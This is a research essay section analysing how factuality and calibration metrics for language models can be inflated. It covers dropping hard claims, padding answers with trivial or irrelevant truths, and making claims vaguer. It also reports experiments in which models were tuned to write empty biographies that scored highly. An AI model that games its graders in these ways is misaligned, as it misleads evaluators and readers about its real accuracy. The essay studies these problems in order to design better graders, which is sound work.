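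The cutoff also rises as the answer shrinks. Under the logarithmic score, the claims about the chemist have expected honest scores of 0 (her field), −0.20 (the decade), −0.61 (Geneva), −0.67 (the year) and −0.69 (the prize), which average −0.44. The decade is above that average, so dropping it first would lower the score. But once the model has dropped the prize, the year and Geneva, the two remaining claims average −0.10, and dropping the decade would raise the score. The process stops only when all the remaining claims have the same expected score.

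In training, this could happen gradually, with the model learning to skip the hardest claim first and then the next-hardest.

### Better calibration without better self-knowledge

Omission can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model writes ten claims. Five are easy, and it gives them 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time. The other five are hard, and it gives them 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. Its expected calibration error is 15 percentage points, but would be zero if it left out the hard claims.

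Now suppose training only teaches the model to drop four of the hard claims. The calibration error falls to 5 points, and the average squared error of the confidences falls from 0.17 to 0.06. The model is still just as overconfident about hard claims, and anyone who asked it about the four missing ones would find the same 30-point gap. To rule out improvement that comes from dropping claims, an evaluator needs to test the model on claims the model didn't choose.

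### LoVeC's free and fixed text

Zhang and colleagues did run such a test on LoVeC, their training method with an averaged logarithmic reward. The model gives each sentence a confidence from 0 to 10. In their published code, a sentence can earn up to 31.6 points for a well-judged confidence and up to 1.5 more for being correct. Working through the code gives these rewards for a single sentence:

| Sentence | Confidence | Expected reward |
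|---|---|---|
| Certainly true | 10 | 33.1 |
| Certainly false | 0 | 31.6 |
| Equally likely to be true or false | 5 | 27.7 |
| Certainly false | 10 | −31.6 |

(The code also raises each score to the power of 1.5, which makes the rule slightly improper. A model that is 70% sure would do best by reporting about 72%, but this hardly matters when confidences come in tenths.)

Like other rewards for correctness, the bonus doesn't discourage omission, because it makes certain truths look slightly better still compared with uncertain claims.

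In the fixed-text test, the model rated sentences that the original model had written, so it couldn't improve its results by choosing easier claims, as it could when it wrote its own text. The table compares models before and after reinforcement learning. The "before" versions had only learned to imitate example answers with confidences. The figures are average squared errors in percent, so lower is better. WildHallu covers topics from real chatbot conversations, Bios covers people, and PopQA covers a mix of people, places, films and companies.

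| Model and dataset | Fixed text | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, WildHallu | 9.1 → 5.7 | 8.9 → 6.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Bios | 16.6 → 8.5 | 16.6 → 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, PopQA | 18.0 → 11.3 | 19.4 → 10.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, WildHallu | 8.0 → 7.3 | 7.3 → 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bios | 18.8 → 10.7 | 11.5 → 8.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, PopQA | 25.8 → 13.1 | 19.4 → 8.5 |

The free-text results improved more than the fixed-text results in only two of the six rows, which is evidence against the models having mainly learned to choose easier claims. The models also got better at judging the fixed text, whose sentences they hadn't chosen, so at least part of the improvement is real self-knowledge. The strongest sign of omission is Gemma's result on WildHallu, where the error fell by 3.0 points on free text and only 0.7 on fixed text. Leaving out difficult claims would produce this gap, but so would a model judging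 its own sentences better than someone else's.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on pairs of answers with identical sentences and different confidences, much as Liu and Wang did. This method can't reward omission, because both answers in a pair make the same claims. On free text, Llama's errors on the three datasets were 6.3, 9.2 and 10.3 with this method, against 6.0, 10.1 and 10.1 with reinforcement learning. So a model can get nearly all of this improvement without changing its claims.

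### The check for gaming

Zhang and colleagues then looked for reward hacking, or raising the reward in ways the designers didn't intend. They compared Llama's answers on WildHallu before any of this training with its answers after reinforcement learning. Average length fell from 134 words to 131, and factuality rose from 0.72 to 0.73. The variety of sentences within an answer and the variety of vocabulary stayed about the same, and there were no repetition loops or copied prompts in 100 manually checked samples. They concluded that there was no evidence of reward hacking.

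This rules out a collapse into a few safe sentences. It would probably also have caught the model replacing many hard claims with easy ones, since factuality would have risen. But they didn't count claims, and the check is too coarse to detect mild omission. In a sample they checked by hand, the answers had about six sentences each. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 claims per sentence for ChatGPT, which would give about 27 claims per answer. If the model dropped one claim that was 50% likely to be true, the answer would shrink to about 129 words and its factuality would rise to 0.73, which is close to what they found. They also ran the check only on Llama, so it can't explain Gemma's result on WildHallu.

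The reason omission didn't become widespread is conjecture, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version without the features that might have prevented it. One is a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which discourages very short answers. The prompts in their examples also ask for a paragraph, and a model that almost never writes one-sentence answers has little chance to learn that they are rewarded.

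Reward sizes may matter too. Lowering the confidence on a certainly false claim from 10 to 0 gains 63 points, while replacing a claim honestly rated 50-50 with a certainly true one gains about 5. Early training should therefore mostly correct overconfidence. By the end of the run, the average reward had risen from 13.9 to 29.8, not far below the maximum of 33.1. Switching to easier claims would account for a larger share of the remaining gains, so a longer run would be a harder test of whether the model avoids difficult claims.

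### Forecasters who skip questions

Human forecasters face the same incentive, and some platforms try to remove it by subtracting the crowd's score from each forecaster's, since a hard question is hard for everyone. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who wants a good average should still skip any question on which she expects to beat the crowd by less than she usually does. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and she knows it won't happen. They calculate that correcting the crowd would give her an advantage of 0.00125, while good forecasters tend to average 0.05 or more. The problem disappears if the platform adds up the advantages instead of averaging them.

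Metaculus ran into related problems when it redesigned its rankings in late 2023. Its Peer score compares a forecaster's logarithmic score with everyone else's on the same question, so that the average forecaster gets 0. When Metaculus tried ranking people by their average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus settled on averaging over at least 40 questions, counting any that a forecaster was short of 40 as zeros, but it acknowledged that an average could still discourage strategic users from answering some questions.

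According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the current rule divides the sum of a forecaster's Peer scores by her total coverage, or by 30 if her coverage is lower. Coverage here measures participation, with each question counted by the share of its lifetime for which she had a forecast in place. Until she reaches 30, the denominator is fixed, so answering any question on which she expects to beat her peers raises her expected score. After that, the score is an average again, so if she has averaged 20 points over 40 fully covered questions, answering another on which she expects 10 points would lower her average to about 19.8.

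Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's tournament result since March 2024 has been the sum of her Peer scores on all the questions, with 0 for any she skips. If she skips a question on which she expects 10 points, she gives up those 10 points. The rule works because the organisers set the list of questions. A model writing a biography has no such list unless the grader supplies one.

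### Filtering that helps the reader

Leaving out a claim sometimes helps the reader. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model describes stiff person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and wrongly says that antibiotics are a common treatment. The model gives this sentence a confidence of 2 out of 10, but many readers would rather not see it at all.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models to filter out unreliable claims. The model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then writes its answer from the reliable steps. To create training examples, the researchers used the fact-checking tool VeriScore to measure the share of claims in each step that web searches supported. They labeled steps below a threshold as unreliable and had GPT-5 rewrite the answers to remove or soften whatever depended on those steps. In a sample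 of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised VeriScore's factuality measure from 68% to 80%.

They justify the threshold by the penalty for errors, much as in the quiz from Kalai and colleagues. If stating a true claim gains u₁ and stating a false one loses u₂, a claim is worth stating when its probability of being true is above u₂/(u₁ + u₂). Removing other claims from the answer changes the cutoff under an averaged score but not this threshold. The researchers got their best results with thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5. A filter set at 0.4 would keep all five claims about the chemist, while maximizing an averaged score would leave only the claim about her field.

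This training raised the average factual precision of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, from 63% to 72% on five benchmarks and made its answers 61% shorter. Recall, which here measures how many supported claims an answer contains, fell only from 80% to 79%. Recall fell more for the smaller Qwen3-8B, from 79% to 73%, while precision rose from 60% to 71%. Further training on a larger model's feedback recovered part of the lost recall.

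These recall figures don't show whether the filter kept the claims readers needed. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by a typical number for the benchmark, capped at 100%, and every supported claim counts equally. A model could replace the claim about the chemist's prize with an easier one and keep the same recall. The threshold formula also gives every true claim the same value. If a true statement about the prize did three times as much good as a false one did harm, the right threshold for that claim would be 25%.

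### What OpenAI reports

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it published counts of correct claims per response, which help to show whether a lower error rate reflects more knowledge or just fewer claims. gpt-5-main, which OpenAI describes as the successor to GPT-4o, had a lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (9.6% against 12.9%) but also fewer correct claims per response (5.9 against 6.8). If every claim was either correct or incorrect, gpt-5-main made roughly 0.4 fewer wrong claims per response and 0.9 fewer right ones. By the same calculation, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.8 fewer wrong claims per response than its predecessor, o3, and 0.5 fewer right ones.

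More recent system cards emphasize errors. The August update in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes two measures, the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the share of responses with any error and the share that repeat an error users had flagged in earlier conversations. Neither discussion mentions a count of correct claims.

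The share of responses with any error is especially sensitive to the number of claims in each response. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a response with eight claims has a 34% chance of containing an error, and a response with four claims has a 19% chance. A model could therefore nearly halve this measure by making half as many claims, with no improvement in accuracy per claim. It could also avoid repeating a flagged error by not mentioning the subject.

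Some evidence suggests that shorter answers needn't be less useful. On HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against a list of criteria, GPT-5.6 Sol gave answers about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's and scored slightly higher before any adjustment for length (52.1 against 50.9). GPT-6 Astra's answers on the same test were about as long as those from the version of GPT-5.6 Sol it was compared with. But without a count of correct claims, it's unclear whether the same is true of the prompts OpenAI used to measure factual errors.

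## Padding answers with trivial, repeated or irrelevant truths

A count of correct claims, like the one OpenAI published for GPT-5, makes omission easier to detect. But a model can raise that count, along with many other scores, by adding true claims that the reader has no use for. Padding takes three forms:

- A trivial claim tells the reader something they already believed, such as that the chemist worked in chemistry.
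- A repeated claim restates something already in the answer, such as a second sentence about her move to Geneva.
- An irrelevant claim may be new to the reader but has no bearing on the question, such as that her street had a bakery.

A grader can detect trivial claims by comparing the answer with what the reader already knew, and repeated claims by comparing the claims with each other. Neither comparison would catch the irrelevant claim about the bakery, which the reader couldn't have guessed and which appears only once, so the grader also has to consider what the reader asked.

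### How padding raises a score

When the total score adds k for each claim, any trivial, repeated or irrelevant claim with a positive expected score raises the expected total, as the paraphrases of the chemist's field did.

Under an average, padding works by dilution. The errors stay in the answer but make up a smaller share of it. If an answer has n claims and a share r of them is true, adding j true claims raises factual precision to (nr + j)/(n + j). To reach a target precision R, the model needs

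j = n(R − r)/(1 − R)

extra truths. An answer with ten claims, five of them false, needs 15 extra truths to reach 80% and 40 to reach 90%. The reader still gets the same five false claims.

The chemist's full biography has an expected factual precision of 75%. Restating her field five more times raises this to 87.5% and halves the average Brier penalty. Padding also lowers calibration error. If a model is overconfident about half of its claims and has a calibration error of 15 percentage points, adding an equal number of obvious truths at full confidence cuts the error to 7.5 points.

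A model that maximizes its average score would gain more by leaving out its uncertain claims than by padding, because padding dilutes their effect on the average but never removes it. Padding matters more when the model has a reason to keep the uncertain claims, such as a user who asked for them or a judge who penalizes gaps.

Omission and padding are also harder to detect together than separately. If the model replaces the claim about the prize with another sentence about chemistry, the answer still has five claims, and the expected number of correct ones rises from 3.75 to 4.25. Checking the answer's length or counting its correct claims would not reveal that the reader has lost the claim about the prize.

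### Empty biographies with high scores

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave an early systematic demonstration of how easily padding inflates factual precision scores. They point out that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by writing ten times that he is a human.

To find out whether a model could learn this style, the researchers wrote two sample biographies for each of five people. One was empty, with claims such as that the person has a name, can breathe when alive and won't live forever. The other repeated an easy fact, so a footballer's biography stated in 20 ways that he plays football. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write many more biographies based on these samples. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model to write empty text and another to write repetitive text in response to an ordinary request for a biography.

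Before this tuning, the model's biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%. The empty biographies scored 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% when tuned to write empty biographies, so by this measure it was far more factual than Mistral before tuning. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2 (35.4%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model needs at least some information about a person before repeating it can raise its score.

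To test dilution directly, they also took the supported claims from ordinary biographies, made about half of them false, and added sentences from the models they had trained to pad. With fewer than ten added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

### How Core filters the claims

Core, the filter that Jiang and colleagues propose, works between the splitting of an answer and the checking of its claims:

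1. A language model splits the answer into claims, as in FActScore.
2. An entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, compares every pair of claims. If either claim in a pair follows from the other, Core can keep only one of them.
3. Another model estimates how surprising each claim is, given a list of stock facts. For biographies there are nine, including that the person exists, breathes, is famous and has some abilities.
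4. Core chooses the permitted set of claims with the most total surprise.
5. The grader checks only those claims, and the score is the share that are true.

Written as an optimization problem, with xᵢ = 1 if Core keeps claim i and 0 if it drops it, the fourth step is to

maximize w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse.

Another constraint requires a minimum share of the chosen claims to follow from the passages they came from, because splitting sometimes distorts the text.

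The weight w is −log P(claim | stock fact), calculated with whichever stock fact makes the claim most likely, minus a small constant. A claim that follows from a stock fact has a probability near 1 and almost no surprise, so subtracting the constant makes its weight negative and Core drops it. The weight also helps against padding that the entailment test can't catch. For example, a model could write that the chemist wasn't born in 1724, or in 1725, and so on, and none of these claims entails another. But if each has a probability of 99.9% for a typical person, its surprise is only 0.001, and a slightly larger constant removes them all.

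The weights also determine which of two overlapping claims Core keeps. Suppose the biography gives the chemist's birth as both 1924 and the 1920s. The year entails the decade, so Core keeps only the year, the more surprising claim. Adding the decade would raise the expected score from 60% to 77.5% under plain factual precision, but it leaves the score at 60% under Core.

A model might also list every possible answer. If it writes that a coin landed heads and tails, a grader that splits this into two claims gives it 50%, because one of them is true. Core keeps the combined claim, because it is much less probable than it would be if the two claims were unrelated, and gives it a score of 0.

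The table shows factual precision in percent, before and after filtering. The ordinary answers come from the untuned Mistral model, and the empty and repetitive ones come from the tuned versions.

| Metric and subject | Ordinary | Empty | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, biographies | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| SAFE, biographies | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
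| FActScore, geography | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| SAFE, medicine | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

With Core, ordinary answers score highest in every row. In the dilution test, the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the originals. In medicine, though, the filter lowered the score of ordinary answers by 12 points. Those answers may have contained more obvious truths than the others, or the filter may have removed claims that readers would have wanted.

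### What the filter leaves in

Core depends on its entailment models. Jiang and colleagues replaced the model that compares claims with two others, and the scores of individual biographies correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. This is reassuring, but they used ordinary biographies, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when a model is trained to maximize its Core score. That training would reward paraphrases that the entailment model fails to recognize.

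Core also does little about omission. Surprise affects which claims the grader checks, but every checked claim counts equally. A biography that says only "She worked in chemistry" still scores 100%, even though this reader already knew that the subject was a chemist. Core keeps one copy of the claim because it doesn't follow from the stock facts about people in general, such as being famous and having some abilities.

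Irrelevant claims pass the filter too. For example, the claim that there is a bakery on her street is surprising and doesn't overlap with other claims. Jiang and colleagues offer an optional relevance test, which multiplies a claim's weight by 1 if it is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The test judges the sentence a claim came from, so it might miss the bakery claim if the model wrote that she moved to Geneva and lived near a bakery.

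### Scores for phrases with no content

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found a cruder weakness in metrics that compare a summary with its source document. They tested six such metrics, five that use smaller specialized models and one that prompts GPT-4o-mini to rate the summary.

The researchers looked for pairs of words that were especially common in high-scoring summaries and used them to build the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence saying that the summary matches the document. On four of the metrics, these phrases alone scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Appending them to a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors did. In one hand-picked example, the score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

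These phrases contain no facts, so they can't dilute errors with truths. The metrics seem to respond to wording that tends to appear in accurate summaries. In another test, closer to padding, Ramprasad and Wallace added random sentences from the source to summaries with known errors. Scores on the same four metrics often rose at least as much as they did after a real correction.

GPT-4o-mini was the most reliable of the six and barely reacted to the empty phrases. This result is relevant to current graders, many of which also prompt a language model. However, GPT-4o-mini sometimes relied on its training instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

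GPT-4o-mini rated each summary as a whole, so its resistance to padding may not carry over to graders that count claims. Jiang and colleagues easily inflated scores from FActScore and SAFE, which also use language models to check claims. Even a perfect checker would mark "she was a chemist" as true every time it appeared. OpenAI's factuality grader lists only the claims relevant to the prompt, which should remove some irrelevant padding, but "she was a chemist" is relevant to a biography, so relevance alone would not exclude it.

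### Do trivial true beliefs make a person more accurate?

Philosophers have studied the same problem for human beliefs. Accuracy-first epistemology evaluates a person's beliefs by how close their confidences are to the truth, often using the Brier score, and usually compares sets of beliefs about the same propositions. In *Epistemic Expansions*, Carr (2015) asked what happens when a person forms beliefs about something new, and found that the obvious ways of combining the scores all have strange consequences.

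If a person's score is the sum of her penalties, every uncertain belief makes it worse. She does best by having no opinion on anything except logical truths and falsehoods. Averaging the penalties has the same result. Suppose she is 80% confident in one truth, a Brier penalty of 0.04, and then becomes 60% confident in another, a penalty of 0.16. Her average penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.10, even though she now favors the right answer on two questions instead of one. Like a model that drops uncertain claims, she could keep improving her average by abandoning beliefs until she held only those she was certain of.

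Summing rewards instead of penalties reverses the problem. Every belief then adds to the total except certainty in a falsehood, so a person gains even by being certain of both a statement and its negation. Carr doesn't rule out summing rewards, because new concepts might always be worth having. One objection is that a person could gain by inventing pointless distinctions, such as a separate name for her friend Rachel on Tuesdays. Carr replies that clutter isn't a problem for an ideally rational thinker. This reply doesn't apply to padded answers, because their readers have limited time.

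Each of these rules implies a value for having no opinion, which corresponds to a claim that a model leaves out. In terms of the Brier reward k − (q − a)², the values are:

| Rule | An unstated claim is worth as much as |
|---|---|
| Sum with k = 0 | Certainty in a truth |
| Average | The average stated claim |
| Sum with k = 0.25 | 50% confidence |
| Sum with k = 1 | Certainty in a falsehood |

Carr considers a version of the third rule in which a belief has positive value if it is "better than chance". 50% isn't always a sensible value for chance, because someone who gave 50% to each of the many cities where the chemist might have lived would have probabilities adding up to far more than 100%. Carr's version uses the most neutral consistent set of probabilities, but which set that is depends on how one divides the possibilities. Geneva gets 50% if the options are Geneva and elsewhere, and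 0.1% if they are a thousand cities.

### Why neither totals nor averages work

The objection to adding up accuracy across beliefs comes from ethics. Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" is that for any world full of excellent lives, there is a better one containing only barely decent lives, provided there are enough of them. In *Repugnant Accuracy*, Talbot (2019) develops the equivalent for beliefs by comparing near-certain knowledge of all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with a vast number of barely accurate guesses about whether there is a particle at some arbitrary place and time. If accuracy is simply added up, enough of these guesses will have a higher total than the wisdom.

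The number of guesses needed isn't very large. With k = 0.25, certainty in a truth is worth 0.25, while 50.1% confidence in a truth is worth about 0.001, so 251 million of these guesses would outweigh a million known truths. Padding takes even fewer claims, because a model states obvious truths with full confidence and each one scores as much as a truth that was hard to find.

Talbot argues against averaging accuracy by comparing a person who knows one truth and has no other beliefs with someone who is omniscient. Both have perfect average accuracy. Worse, the person with one belief has a higher average than someone who is almost certain of every truth about the world.

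There are several possible replies, and Talbot argues that most of them fail:

- A threshold could give value only to very accurate beliefs, for instance those with at least 90% confidence in a truth. But then adding enough 89% beliefs in truths would be worse than adding certainty in a falsehood.
- Each belief could be worth less as the set grows. But then adding good beliefs can be worse than adding a few bad ones, because every addition reduces the value of the beliefs already there.
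- One could refuse to compare sets of beliefs about different propositions. But then omniscience would be no better than knowing one thing.

Applying diminishing returns to the total itself doesn't help either because, as Talbot notes, two sets with the same total accuracy would still have the same value. Rewards that use the logarithm of the number of true claims, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* does in part, have the same problem. Taken alone, the logarithm ranks answers in the same order as the plain count, and doubling the count with paraphrases always adds about 0.69.

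Some philosophers accept the conclusion instead. According to Talbot, Richard Pettigrew does so because he thinks every way of avoiding it is equally implausible. Talbot replies that such a total measures something, but nothing recognizably good. One could also measure the minutes a person spends watching paint dry and work out how to maximize them, but this wouldn't give anyone a reason to do it. The same reply applies to a FActScore of 83% for a biography with no information in it.

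Talbot's own solution separates interesting topics from boring ones. Accurate beliefs about boring topics, such as the number of dust motes on a desk, would be worth either nothing or so little that no number of them could equal one interesting belief. If they had any ordinary positive value, however small, enough of them would outweigh an interesting belief. He points out that ethicists can't use the same solution, because it would mean that some people's lives hardly count. He leaves open what makes a topic interesting, and a very large number of weak guesses about interesting topics might still outweigh knowledge of a few.

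### What this means for scoring answers

According to Talbot, Pettigrew also holds that we should judge whether someone's beliefs are rational by comparing them only with other possible beliefs about the same propositions. Graders can follow this advice when they test honest confidence, as Liu and Wang did with their paired answers. But graders still have to decide whether the biography that mentions the prize is better than the one that omits it, and for that they need to give each claim a value that doesn't depend on its accuracy alone.

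Talbot's solution provides such a value, but he argues that it undermines the usual accuracy-based case for consistent beliefs. If a boring belief has no value however accurate it is, a person loses nothing by being 80% confident in both a boring statement and its negation. According to the review *Searching for Epistemic Norms that Matter*, he argues in a later book that better norms would sometimes permit incoherent or even clearly false beliefs. A grader that multiplied the scores of boring claims by zero would create a similar problem, because the model would have no reason to state honest confidences in them.

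A grader can avoid this by setting k separately for each claim. If it sets k = 0 for the chemist's field and sums the scores, the model gains nothing by stating her field with certainty, however often it repeats the claim, and still loses the squared error if it misjudges the field. Honest confidence remains the best report, provided k doesn't depend on the confidence the model states. The grader could set k = 0.5 for the prize, which would make it worth stating at any confidence. It would have to set k to zero for any claim after the first mention. Averaging the scores instead of summing them would undo much of this, because claims that score zero would still dilute the penalties for others.

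## Making claims vaguer so that they are safer

A model can keep a topic in its answer but commit to less about it, for example by dating a chemist's birth to "the 1920s" instead of "1924". This raises the expected number of correct claims. Checks for omission or padding wouldn't catch it, because the answer doesn't get shorter and contains nothing trivial or repeated.

### Why a vaguer claim is safer

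One claim entails another if the second has to be true whenever the first is. The second claim is then at least as probable as the first, because it is true in all the same cases and possibly in others. For the chemist:

P(born in the 1920s) = P(born in 1924) + P(born in another year of the 1920s)

0.95 = 0.60 + 0.35

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes vagueness in terms of possible worlds, the different ways things could be. A claim commits the speaker to the worlds in which it is true, and a vaguer claim is true in more of them. A claim that is true in every possible world can't be wrong, but it tells the reader nothing, so the paper treats it as equivalent to declining to answer.

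Suppose the biography gives the chemist's field, her birth year, the move to Geneva and the prize. Replacing the year with the decade raises expected factual precision from 70% to 79% and the expected Brier score for the birth claim from −0.24 to about −0.05. Core's entailment test wouldn't prevent this, because it removes the decade only when the answer also gives the year.

Under the Brier score alone, though, a slightly vaguer claim can score worse. Suppose the model is 10% sure of the exact day of birth and 30% sure of the month:

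| Claim | Probability | Brier score | With correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact day | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Month and year | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Year | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Decade | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.90 |

As a claim gets vaguer, its Brier score gets worse and then better, because the Brier score also favours claims that the model thinks are probably false. A model that starts with exact dates and changes its wording in small steps might therefore never get as far as naming only the decade. If the correctness reward is added, every step towards vagueness raises the score. So the reward that discourages deliberate wrong answers probably also makes vagueness easier to learn.

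### Forms of vagueness

Wider dates are only one option. Models that researchers have asked or trained to make claims safer produce several others:

- They widen numerical ranges. The rewriting model that Jiang and colleagues trained changed the claim that Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day cricket internationals to the claim that he played "a positive integer" of them.
- They use loose quantifiers. In an example from Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, the 17 million participants in a charity campaign became "a large number of participants", which would fit almost any figure.
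- They use wording that nobody can check. The rewriting model replaced a birth date of 8 May 1994 with a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate".

A model can also list alternatives. "She moved to Geneva, Zurich or Basel" is at least as probable as "She moved to Geneva". A list of every possibility, such as "heads or tails", is always true.

Some rewrites don't follow from the original claim. At a high confidence setting, the same rewriting model replaced Tim Whitnall's birth date with the claim that no information about it is available. This turns the model's uncertainty into a new claim about the world, which could easily be false. The model also replaced a claim about one Urdu poet's technique with a general statement about Urdu poetry, which is safer but no longer about him. More careful instructions can prevent most of these errors. Goren and colleagues told models to generalise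 one detail at a time, and 96% of the 582 steps they checked by hand produced a vaguer claim that followed from the previous one.

### When the vaguer claim is the better report

Vagueness is often the right choice. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly claimed in a demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. Goren and colleagues point out that Bard could have been correct and still informative by saying only that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets.

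For the chemist, whether giving only the decade leaves out useful information depends on the probability the model assigns to each year. Suppose two models are both 95% sure she was born in the 1920s. The first gives each year of the decade the same probability, 9.5%, so the decade is a fair summary and "1924" would be little more than a guess. The second gives 1924 a probability of 60%. If both write "She was born in the 1920s (95%)", both report their confidence honestly, and any grader that sees only the text must give them the same score, even though the second model's answer leaves out a useful best guess.

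Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, also note that a model's uncertainty isn't directly observable from the text it generates, so they estimate it by sampling several answers to the same question. If the answers give different days for Einstein's birth but always the year 1879, the model can support a claim about the year but not the exact date.

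Agreement between samples is evidence of what a model believes, but the belief can be false. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave 1898 in all 20 samples when asked when the chemist Harold Urey was born, but the correct year is 1893. If training had already taught the model to answer every such question with a decade, sampling would also not reveal the withheld detail, and an evaluator would have to ask for the year explicitly.

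### Finding the level at which answers agree

Jiang and colleagues used sampling to decide how vague a claim should be. They had Llama 3 8B answer each question 100 times and grouped the answers by meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they gradually added similar ones, and at each step GPT-4o wrote a claim that fitted the included answers but not the rest. For the chemist, the claim might start as "1924", covering 60 answers, and become "the 1920s", covering 95.

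The researchers measure how vague a claim is by counting the answers it covers, and they trade this off against accuracy. They used half the questions in a dataset to find how many answers a claim had to cover to reach a target accuracy, then tested that number on the other half. They did this for SimpleQA, which has short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and for Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches. On both, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer and stayed within the range that their statistical guarantee predicted. Asking the model to be less specific worked less well, because it tended to write "someone" or "something" regardless of its confidence.

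The guarantee covers only truth, so a system could satisfy it by being vague about everything. The grader is instructed to accept vague answers, such as "Somebody wrote it" when asked who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, or "2004, 2005" when the correct year is 2004. Jiang and colleagues report that their method gives a small model higher accuracy than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but under these grading rules, higher accuracy doesn't show that the small model knows more.

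Ellinger and Groh trained models to choose the right level of detail. They asked about the birth and death dates and places of well-known people, sampled 20 answers per question, and looked for the most detailed value that at least 16 of the answers supported. They then trained the model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if there was enough usable data but no agreement. Some of the training data covered other kinds of questions.

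For dates, they measure specificity by the width of the interval an answer allows:

credit = log(1000 / width in years) / log(1000 × 365)

A correct century earns 0.18 points, a decade 0.36, a year 0.54 and an exact day 1. A wrong answer loses 1 point, and no answer scores 0. The table shows accuracy on date questions, with the average score in brackets. The last column is for the untrained model's answers after the researchers removed any detail finer than one fixed level. They chose that level afterwards, as the one that gave the highest score.

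| Model | Untrained | Trained | Cut to a fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 14% (−0.74) | 56% (0.03) | 87% (0.03), century |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% (−0.24) | 70% (0.30) | 75% (0.15), year |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61% (0.20) | 70% (0.38) | 84% (0.29), year |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% (−0.03) | 63% (0.16) | 83% (0.30), year |

In the first row, replacing dates with centuries raised the smallest model's accuracy from 14% to 87% without adding any knowledge. Its score of 0.03 is barely better than the 0 it would get for never answering. The vagueness in the second row is more useful. Ministral often knew the year but got the day or month wrong, so removing the day and month nearly doubled its accuracy and still gave the reader a year.

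Training did clearly better than a fixed level only for Ministral, and it did clearly worse for Gemma. The benefit of training also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If wrong answers score 0 instead of −1, training slightly lowers Qwen's score on dates and lowers all four models' scores on places.

### Editing a draft claim by claim

In a long answer, the right level of detail differs from claim to claim. Goren and colleagues have a model write an answer, split it into claims and rate its confidence in each. For every uncertain claim, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. The method keeps the most detailed version whose confidence is above a chosen threshold, or drops the claim if no version is. The model then turns the selected claims back into prose.

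Their measure of specificity is how far a claim narrows down what it could be describing:

information = 1 − log(number of matching entries) / log(number of entries of that type)

The counts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts that lists about 12.4 million people. Of these, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" has an information value of 0.39, "born in England" has 0.28, and "is a person" has 0. The method balances the total information an edited answer keeps against the share of its claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

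In tests of five models, making uncertain claims vaguer led to a smaller share of unsupported claims than deleting them. Averaged over different amounts of retained information, the share was 21% lower for biographies and 13% lower for questions from LongFact, a set of prompts that call for detailed answers.

However, strict thresholds left very little content. In a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, 70% of the original claims were unsupported. The strictest version shown, which describes Cukor at the end of his life as "an older adult", reduced this to 17% but kept only 18% of the information.

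To test whether vaguer answers are more useful, Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 edited answers with the originals, taking both accuracy and detail into account. It preferred the edited version in 58 cases and the original in 21, with 21 ties. But in the 20 comparisons for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, it preferred the original in 12 and the edited version in 3. One possible reason is that GPT-5.2's originals were often just as accurate as the edited versions, so the edits removed detail without removing errors. The sample for GPT-5.2 is small, but the originals might well be preferred for newer and more accurate models too.

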